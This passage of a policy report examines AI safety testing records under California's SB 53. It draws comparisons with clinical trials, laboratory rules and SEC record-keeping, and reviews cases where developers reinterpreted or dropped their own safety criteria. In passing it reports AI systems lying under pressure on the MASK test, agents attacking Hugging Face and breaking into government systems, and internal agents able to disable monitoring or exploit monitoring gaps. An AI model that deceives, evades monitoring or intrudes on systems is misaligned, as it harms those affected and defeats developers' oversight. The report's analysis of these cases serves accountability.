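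The two studies cover different trials and rules, so some of the difference between them may not reflect improvement. DeVito and colleagues also found that compliance had stopped rising after mid-2018 and that the FDA had not fined anyone. The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. By the end of 2024, it had sent only a handful and had still not announced a fine. Most of the sponsors that received a preliminary letter went on to supply their results, which suggests that a letter can be effective when it shows a sponsor that the agency has noticed the missing results.

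Registration itself may have achieved more than the deadline for results, because a sponsor that has to declare its main outcome in advance can't easily pick a more flattering one afterwards. In a 2015 article in *PLOS ONE*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the registry opened, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The sample is small, and standard care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Still, the drop is large, and it is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome late.

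The registry's main advantage is that each entry shows when the trial finished, so anyone can count overdue results without seeing patients' files.

### Rebuilding a study from its raw data

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois was one of the largest American laboratories testing whether drugs, pesticides and other chemicals were toxic to animals. Manufacturers paid for its reports, and regulators used them to decide what could be sold. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, became suspicious of one of its rat studies and examined the underlying data. Investigators found that staff had invented results and had replaced rats that died with new ones without recording it. Regulators judged roughly seven in ten of the company's studies that they reviewed to be invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former officials of fraud.

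The finished reports had looked credible, so the FDA wrote rules about everything beneath them. Its Good Laboratory Practice regulations took effect in 1979. A laboratory must:

- write and approve a protocol for each study;
- record observations promptly, with a date and the name or initials of whoever made them;
- correct a record without hiding the original entry, and give the reason;
- keep a quality assurance unit, separate from the staff running the study, to inspect the work;
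- maintain a master schedule of all the studies it conducts under the rules;
- archive the raw data, usually for between two and five years.

The regulations define raw data as original records needed for the "reconstruction and evaluation" of the final report. An inspector can therefore take a figure in the report, such as the number of rats with tumours, and trace it back to the page where a technician recorded each death. Under the same rules, the company in the imaginary cyber evaluation would have had to produce the harness's original output, which would have exposed the miscounted crashes.

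The master schedule partly addresses the problem of unfiled tests, because a laboratory that ran a study four times should have four entries, whatever it sent to the regulator. But a manufacturer could still use four laboratories, each with an accurate schedule listing one study.

The FDA also has a stronger sanction than a fine. It won't consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection, and it can disqualify a laboratory whose violations undermine its studies. Under the old arrangement, a manufacturer mainly needed a report that looked right. Now it has its own reason to check the laboratory's records, because it could spend years and money on animal tests that it then can't use.

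The evidence that laboratories became more honest is mostly indirect. In 1981, governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed common principles of good practice. They have kept the arrangement for more than four decades, and they probably would have ended it if inspectors had kept finding fabricated animal data. Fraud still occurred, however. Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that measured pesticide residues, falsified results in the 1980s, and its owner went to prison.

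A well-documented study can still use poor methods. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and a large group of scientists criticised regulators for giving special weight to industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, because the studies followed Good Laboratory Practice. The group argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that these studies used methods too insensitive to detect harm, however carefully the laboratories kept records.

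### When the missing message is the offence

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American securities firms to keep their business communications for at least three years. A firm that fails to keep a banker's text message about a deal has broken the rule, even if the message was harmless. The SEC doesn't have to prove what the message contained or that anybody meant to hide it.

For years many firms broke the rule openly. Their employees discussed business on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp, which the firms did not archive, and so did some of the managers responsible for enforcing the policy. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business admitted to this and agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the futures regulator. The SEC said the firm's failure to keep these messages had affected some SEC investigations. By late 2024 the SEC had charged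 more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

The penalties were small for the largest banks. JPMorgan's two came to about 15 hours of its parent company's revenue, and SB 53's fines are trivial by the same measure. But violations were easy to detect. A message has a sender and a recipient, so if one bank handed over a conversation and the other couldn't, investigators could tell that records were missing. They could also check a sample of employees' phones. Each firm could expect to be caught, and could see that its competitors already had been.

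Firms responded by installing software that archives messages and by disciplining staff. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Morgan Stanley had docked some employees' pay, in a few cases by more than $1 million. In September 2024 the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, a small investment bank, but imposed no penalty because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem.

This is good evidence that firms changed how they keep records, but much weaker evidence that bankers commit less fraud. Nobody can measure fraud directly, and some bankers may simply have moved sensitive conversations from text messages to phone calls. Two SEC commissioners also objected that no firm could capture every message. A rule that punishes every gap risks taking up investigators' time with trivial messages, such as lunch plans.

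The SEC's record-keeping rule dates from long before smartphones, and it did little to stop unrecorded texting until the SEC began to enforce it. Sponsors faced clear deadlines for reporting to ClinicalTrials.gov and heavy fines for missing them, but many missed the deadlines while the FDA imposed no fines.

### What the stronger rules had in common

In the two fields where record-keeping rules had force, the regulator could act when a record was missing. An animal study without raw data can't support an application, and a securities firm that hasn't kept its messages has committed an offence. New York's agency couldn't treat a missing audit as a violation without first showing that the employer was required to have one. The FDA could see that trial results were missing but mostly chose not to punish anyone.

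Inspectors could also compare the company's account with another record, such as a laboratory's archive or the other bank's copy of a message, whereas an English health official who received only a percentage had nothing to check it against. The company also couldn't easily avoid the rule by changing how it described its activities. Bankers don't decide whether the SEC's rule applies to them, but employers in New York could describe their software as one factor among many, and ambulance services could reclassify a call.

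Volkswagen does not fit this pattern well. Its official records were accurate and the eventual penalties were enormous, yet the deception lasted for years because the test was predictable. To catch this kind of deception, a regulator needs tests that the company cannot predict and the car's software cannot recognize.

The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Toxicologists had decades to agree on how to count tumours in rats, and the rats changed little between studies. AI developers replace their models several times a year and their tests almost as often, so a detailed rule on how to run a test could be obsolete before an inspector used it. Anyone can buy a car and drive it with a sensor in the exhaust, but outsiders can test a released AI model only with its public safeguards on, and they can't buy a model that a company uses only internally. Patients in England knew how long they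 had waited, whereas the disasters that AI safety tests are meant to prevent have mostly not happened, so a regulator has few outcomes to compare with the scores.

The cases are also a biased sample. Volkswagen and Industrial Bio-Test are famous because somebody caught them. The comparison can't include undiscovered frauds, and routine honest testing doesn't make the news. Readers can learn from these cases how a measurement can fail, but little about how often it does.

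The most important difference may be that an AI developer under SB 53 sets its own threshold and can rewrite it when a model is about to cross it. Volkswagen had to cheat because it couldn't change the legal limit on nitrogen oxides.

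## When AI developers reinterpret, drop or stop reporting their own criteria

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the company to follow it. The more precise a promise is, the more easily the state can prove that the company broke it. Several developers have already departed from their published criteria or been accused of it. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's limit on lying, a watchdog twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development. No regulator had publicly ruled on any of these cases by early December 2026.

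### The cost of a precise promise

Suppose two developers run the imaginary cyber evaluation on similar models, and both get the corrected result of 20.3%. The first has promised never to release a model that succeeds in 20% or more of completed runs, while the second has promised to consider the results as part of an overall judgement. If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers would have good reason to suggest removing the 20% limit from the framework before the next release, which SB 53 allows.

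The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, considers this a very low standard. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), he says a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

A precise promise has some value to the company that makes it. A developer with a 20% limit and a result of 12% can easily show a customer or a court that it complied. This is most useful to a company that expects to stay well below its limit, but developers can't be sure of that when each new model is much more capable than the last.

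### High cyber risk, with or without autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of safety rules. Within days, the Midas Project complained that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research.

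OpenAI replied that the rating alone did not trigger the safeguards. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

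OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its plan is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But the company explained this reading in the same document that announced the High rating, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had always read the rule that way. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

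The system card gives both sides some support. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It also describes the model's results on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, so its improved autonomy may still fall short of what sabotage would require.

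OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently for the two abilities. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model was capable enough, although it had no good test that could have provided such evidence. Had it applied the cyber standard to autonomy, it might well have had to add the safeguards even under its own reading.

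The complaint depends almost entirely on how the rule is interpreted, because OpenAI was open about the safeguards it had. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. If a court accepted the Midas Project's interpretation, the state could use the system card as evidence of a breach.

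California's attorney general has not said whether he looked into the complaint, and in February his office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. The attack involved different, experimental models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

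### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, including where it goes beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably harder to enforce under SB 53 than it was in February.

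The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as still exploratory.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

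Whether the missing tiers break the law depends on what OpenAI promised, which is less than the complaint suggests. The company says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and published the reasoning, it could argue that it had kept its promise.

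This defence works best for cyber risk, where the definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, a reader can infer that it belongs in Tier 3.

Nobody can make the same inference for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework, as the Midas Project points out, has no assessment of that risk. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does cover related evidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning there that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. But test results are not a conclusion about how much risk the model poses, and OpenAI says in its framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from loss of control.

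A tier for Astra would have been informative. Tier 2 includes models that can reliably evade detection, and OpenAI gives the example of a model that finds and exploits gaps in monitoring when it has an incentive to. The internal agents that could disable OpenAI's monitoring resemble this example, but outsiders can't tell how reliably the agents could do it.

Forlini also reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. In it, OpenAI says that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and won't deploy a model with unacceptable risks unless it reduces them. The Midas Project was able to make its February complaint because it could point to a rating and to safeguards that seemed to follow from it. A critic would struggle to make the same argument under the new framework, even if OpenAI had published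 every tier.

OpenAI later changed the Astra system card twice, but neither change appears to have added the risk tiers. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but it didn't mention risk tiers. He did not bring his November lawsuit under SB 53.

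### Which models a rule covers

xAI's limit on lying left much less room for interpretation. It relied on MASK, a test that compares what a model asserts under pressure to lie with what it answers when asked neutrally. Under the framework that xAI published in August 2025, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on this test, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

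xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this, since a programmer rarely puts a coding tool under the kind of pressure that MASK simulates. But a coding agent can also lie, for instance by claiming that a program passed its tests. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with agents than with chatbots. The exemption would have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the framework a week earlier, before it had a model that needed one.

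SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI didn't violate it. If the company had done the same thing in 2026 under the same framework, the attorney general could have started with two published numbers, the 50% limit and the 71.9% score. OpenAI's disputes, by contrast, require a close reading of several documents. xAI deserves some credit for stating a limit that anyone could check and publishing a score above it, because it could have avoided the embarrassment by leaving out either number.

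xAI went on reporting the score at least as far as Grok 4.1 Thinking, which got 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. It is a very narrow pass. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lied exactly half of the time would score 49% or lower by luck about 27% of the time. A model that lies almost half of the time under pressure is also hard to call honest.

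Google had a similar dispute over whether it had released a new model. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said it had also done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

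A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Google's internal records would show whether this is true. But even if Google was right about the underlying model, a rise in score from 31.1% to 84.6% looks like a material increase.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the company had adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0, published in February 2026. Anthropic says the new policy relies on roadmaps for future safeguards and regular reports on risk.

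Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained the change by telling *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If other companies would build the same models anyway, a pause could set Anthropic back a great deal and reduce the danger only slightly.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave as a reason that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He is defending his own company, but he had little to gain by admitting to the pressure, so that part of his account is fairly credible.

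The pressure he describes is the one behind Goodhart's law. It can sway even an honest engineer who has to decide whether crashed runs count as failures, knowing that one answer will stop the company's work for months.

If Karnofsky is right, removing the automatic pause could make Anthropic's assessments more candid. But it also makes a candid assessment less useful to outsiders, because finding that a model is dangerous no longer obliges the company to stop. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with their prediction, although it doesn't show that the company acted in bad faith.

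Dropping the pledge probably didn't violate SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 has a similar structure. Both companies now keep detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and more general ones in the document the state can enforce.

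California may still be able to hold companies to their voluntary policies through its Unfair Competition Law. If the court agrees with the state Attorney General's Office that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, moving promises out of the legal framework will protect developers less than they may have expected.

### A benchmark that OpenAI retired openly

Developers sometimes have to abandon a measure because it no longer works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases, which rejected correct solutions.

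That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly, without knowing which answers the test expected, might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. The two faults shift scores in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so a simple correction could not fix them.

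OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, as a replacement. It had already published GPT-5.2's results on both tests in December 2025, so readers could compare them. The benchmark was public, so outsiders could also examine the problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the test "Flawed" in September. OpenAI didn't use this score to decide whether to release a model, so it had less reason to retire the test at a convenient moment than it would with a safety threshold.

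Safety tests also need replacing because models improve so quickly. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, OpenAI had largely replaced an older set of tests for prohibited content because it was nearly saturated, meaning models did so well that their scores barely distinguished them. OpenAI had also stopped reporting results on high-school and university-level hacking challenges, and now used only professional ones.

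Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score can help rule out a danger, but a model that passes everything may or may not be dangerous in practice. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because the model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests and the company could no longer rule out the danger. If a rule forced developers to use the same tests forever, regulators would learn less from the scores each year.

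### Telling retirement from omission

A company may stop reporting a score because the test is no longer useful or because the result is embarrassing. The cases above suggest three signs that the test was the problem: the company gives a reason, offers a replacement, and reports the old and new measures together for at least one model.

A developer that changes or drops a criterion should give a reason specific enough for others to check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified reported how many problems were flawed, and others could look for the same flaws. An explanation is also more believable if the company gives it before it knows how its next model scores, rather than afterwards, as xAI did with its coding model.

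A replacement test should measure the same danger as the test it replaces. A developer that drops a test of whether its model lies and adds one of whether the model writes secure code has stopped measuring dishonesty.

Reporting both measures together is the hardest sign to fake, because it shows what the change does to the result. Suppose the company in the cyber evaluation replaces its forty tasks with harder ones and keeps its 20% limit:

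| Model | Success rate on old tasks | Success rate on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 12% | 7.5% |
| Latest model | 24% | 15% |

The latest model would fail the old test but passes the new one. Both models score five-eighths as much on the new tasks as on the old, so a limit as strict as the original would be about 12.5%. Two models are too few to set the new limit precisely, but enough to show that keeping it at 20% weakens the rule. A company that published only the 15% score would hide this weakening, even if it had excellent reasons for choosing harder tasks.

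OpenAI did something close to this when it added four new scenarios to its simulated networks and ran them on GPT-5.3-Codex and two earlier models. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios and 2 of the 4 new ones. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the older scenarios and none of the new ones. Readers can therefore see that the newer model improved on both sets.

The same results show how easily changing a test can distort a comparison. OpenAI lists no results on the new scenarios for a third earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, but gives it a footnoted combined pass rate of 47%, which matches 7 passes out of 15. The model passed 7 of the 11 scenarios with listed results, or 64%.

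| Change | Stated reason | Replacement | Old and new measures reported together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified | Flawed problems; models had seen some in training | SWE-bench Pro | Yes, for GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI adds cyber scenarios | To test more skills | Harder scenarios alongside the old ones | Yes, for three models |
| OpenAI requires autonomy as well as High cyber capability | Ambiguous wording | Substitute tests and expert judgement | No |
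| OpenAI publishes no loss-of-control tier | None specific to the tiers | Alignment tests without a tier | No |
| xAI exempts a coding model from its MASK limit | The model is for coding | None | No new measure, but xAI published the failing score |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition; pressure on assessments | Roadmaps and risk reports | No |

The signs don't prove motive. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for a change that also suited it commercially, and OpenAI may have overlooked the tiers rather than hidden them. The signs are also less useful for judging promises than tests. Anthropic could have published what its old policy would have required for each new model, to show readers when the missing pledge made a difference, but a company can't follow both policies when one requires a pause and the other lets it continue.

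SB 53 requires a developer only to give a reason, and only when it materially changes its framework. A developer that stops reporting a test its framework never named doesn't have to explain or announce the change.

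## Objections to compulsory records and the rules proposed to meet them

The best argument for making test records compulsory is that a developer that publishes safety results voluntarily can stop when the results become embarrassing. The cost of keeping records is a poor objection, because a company can store every transcript from a large test for a few dollars. A better objection is that companies that must hand over bad results may avoid looking for them, and none of the three American state laws requires a developer to run any particular test. California's governor released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would change this, but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

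### Why voluntary records are not enough

Outsiders can't check most safety claims because they have no access to internal models or to released models with their safeguards removed. Even invited evaluators may see little. METR had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised California on its recommendations, said that the cafeteria at a frontier developer gets more oversight than its models do (*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, Newsroom America, 2026). He was exaggerating a little, but California officials need a subpoena to see a developer's test files, whereas a health inspector can walk into the kitchen.

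Voluntary reporting has also been patchy. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. No American law required such reports at the time.

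Under a voluntary system, companies can also suffer for being candid, as xAI did when it published its failing score on lying. If every developer has to report its score on the same measure, a company gains much less by keeping quiet.

The third argument is that legislators need evidence to write better rules. To decide whether a 20% limit on successful cyberattacks is sensible, they would want results from several developers, calculated in the same way, and some idea of what each model did after release. Results that companies volunteer are biased because bad ones are more likely to be missing. Good records could also justify dropping a rule, for instance by showing that a costly test never predicts anything.

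Some developers now accept part of this. Chen reports, for example, that when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, it proposed requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security.

### What compliance costs

The largest cost figure in the debate comes from CCIA, the trade group that opposed Illinois's audit. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

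Wagener's analysis is poor evidence about the burden of safety records. He counted 131 AI laws that states had enacted in 2025, on many subjects, and at that point only California had a frontier safety law. A duty on a handful of developers could slow adoption by everyone else if it delayed new models, but he didn't estimate that effect separately.

Storing the evidence costs almost nothing, far less than staff time, lawyers and auditors. If each of the 400 runs in the imaginary cyber evaluation produced a million tokens, or about four megabytes of text, the transcripts would take up 1.6 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, the company could keep them for five years for about $2.

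Size thresholds are the usual remedy, and all three states have adopted them. If an annual audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could have to pay for an audit after taking in only $50 million over three years, and the same audit would take about 6% of its average annual revenue. But that developer would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over those years, so the audit would add at most about 0.3% to its average annual AI spending.

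A threshold still creates a jump in costs for a company that crosses it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and calls its audit and evaluation requirements a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the top tier. Whether these requirements protect existing companies from competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and evaluations. The 2025 California Report suggested considering a model's capabilities and number of commercial users as well as computing power, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. This would more reliably catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but companies would find it harder to predict which rules apply, since they might not know a model's capabilities until after training.

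### Conflicting rules and a single filing

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His clearest example, given at a panel on 1 December, was from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so, according to Keith, and a company may be unable to meet both requirements.

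The frontier safety laws rarely conflict in this way, because a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. But its lawyers still have to check each incident against several definitions, which duplicates work and does little for safety.

A single filing that several regulators accept would remove much of the work of filing separately with each. Since the early 2000s, drug companies have used the Common Technical Document to organise applications in the same way for American, European and Japanese regulators, each of which makes its own decision. In AI, SB 53 already allows this for incident reports. OpenAI's framework would go further and have Congress adopt the requirements that the three state laws share.

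Khan points out that the existing state, federal and European arrangements don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so these would have to be agreed on first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. But a form based on what the state laws have in common would contain no raw test results.

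### The fight over preemption

A shared form does not settle whether a state may ask for more. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 because they wanted uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found parts of the law thoughtful, but said the "biggest danger" was that it set a precedent for states, rather than Congress, to lead.

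Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

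The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would have let them regulate how AI is used. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as being "federalized" under the bill. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who shared the December panel with Schruers, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

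Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would probably prevent New York from restoring its dropped requirement that developers keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could have stricter laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes, and she may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

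Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate, and many more to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

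A federal floor, which states could exceed, wouldn't give industry the uniformity it wants, although states would have less reason to add to strong federal rules. A federal ceiling would provide that uniformity, but it would also stop states from correcting Congress's mistakes. Khan worries most that Congress might override state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, which would leave no functioning rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal system is running.

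### Keeping dangerous details secret

Some test records are dangerous. If a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, anyone who reads the transcript has those instructions too. A record of how testers drew out a model's best performance could help a competitor or an attacker do the same.

The remedy is to give different readers different parts of the record. In the cyber evaluation, the public might see the success rate, the counting rule and the number of crashed runs. An auditor would read all 400 transcripts on secure premises, and the regulator would get the auditor's unredacted report and could ask for any transcript. The EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act take this approach in part. California's November recommendations would have auditors give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns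 of dangerous AI models*.

Tiered access works badly if the developer alone decides what goes in each tier. Khan notes that under OpenAI's framework, a company would write its own report and withhold material in categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The annual audit would not check the redactions or whether the report was complete. She recommends a fixed list of contents, a confidential full copy for a regulator, and someone with authority to settle disputes over redactions. The fixed list would help with the omissions that current laws allow, because if a form has a box for the number of excluded runs, a company has to fill it in, redact it or leave it visibly blank.

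Trade secrets also raise a constitutional issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that safety data on pesticides could be a company's property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law did not promise confidentiality. A legislature can therefore avoid much of the problem by stating in advance which data the government will publish.

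Leaks are harder to rule out. AI agents broke into government systems in 2026, and a regulator's archive of every developer's most dangerous transcripts would be an attractive target. The regulator could leave the files with the developers and hold only hashes, but then it would depend on the developers to keep the files and produce them.

### The incentive not to look

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied how compulsory disclosure can deter companies from testing their products. Once a company has information about a risk, compulsory disclosure is better for consumers. But in their model, companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent if they don't like what they find.

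Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of a bad result. Publishing a good result would bring the developer $5 million in business, and publishing a bad one would cost it $10 million in lost sales and lawsuits.

| Rule | Developer's expected gain from testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| It may hide a bad result | 0.7 × 5 − 1 = $2.5 million | Yes |
| It must publish any result | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = −$0.5 million | No |
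| It must publish, but legal protection halves the cost of a bad result | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 − 1 = $1 million | Yes |

The example leaves out customers who treat silence as a bad sign and engineers who want to know whether their model is dangerous, both of whom make testing more likely. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the disclosure rule makes no difference if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, even when they weren't careless. Such liability wouldn't help much with a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

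One remedy is to require testing rather than leave the decision to the company. The EU has required it for models with systemic risk since August 2025. OpenAI's framework includes a compulsory evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. According to Khan, however, the center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A company could also comply with a testing requirement by using weak prompts and little computing power, unless the regulator set minimum standards for both.

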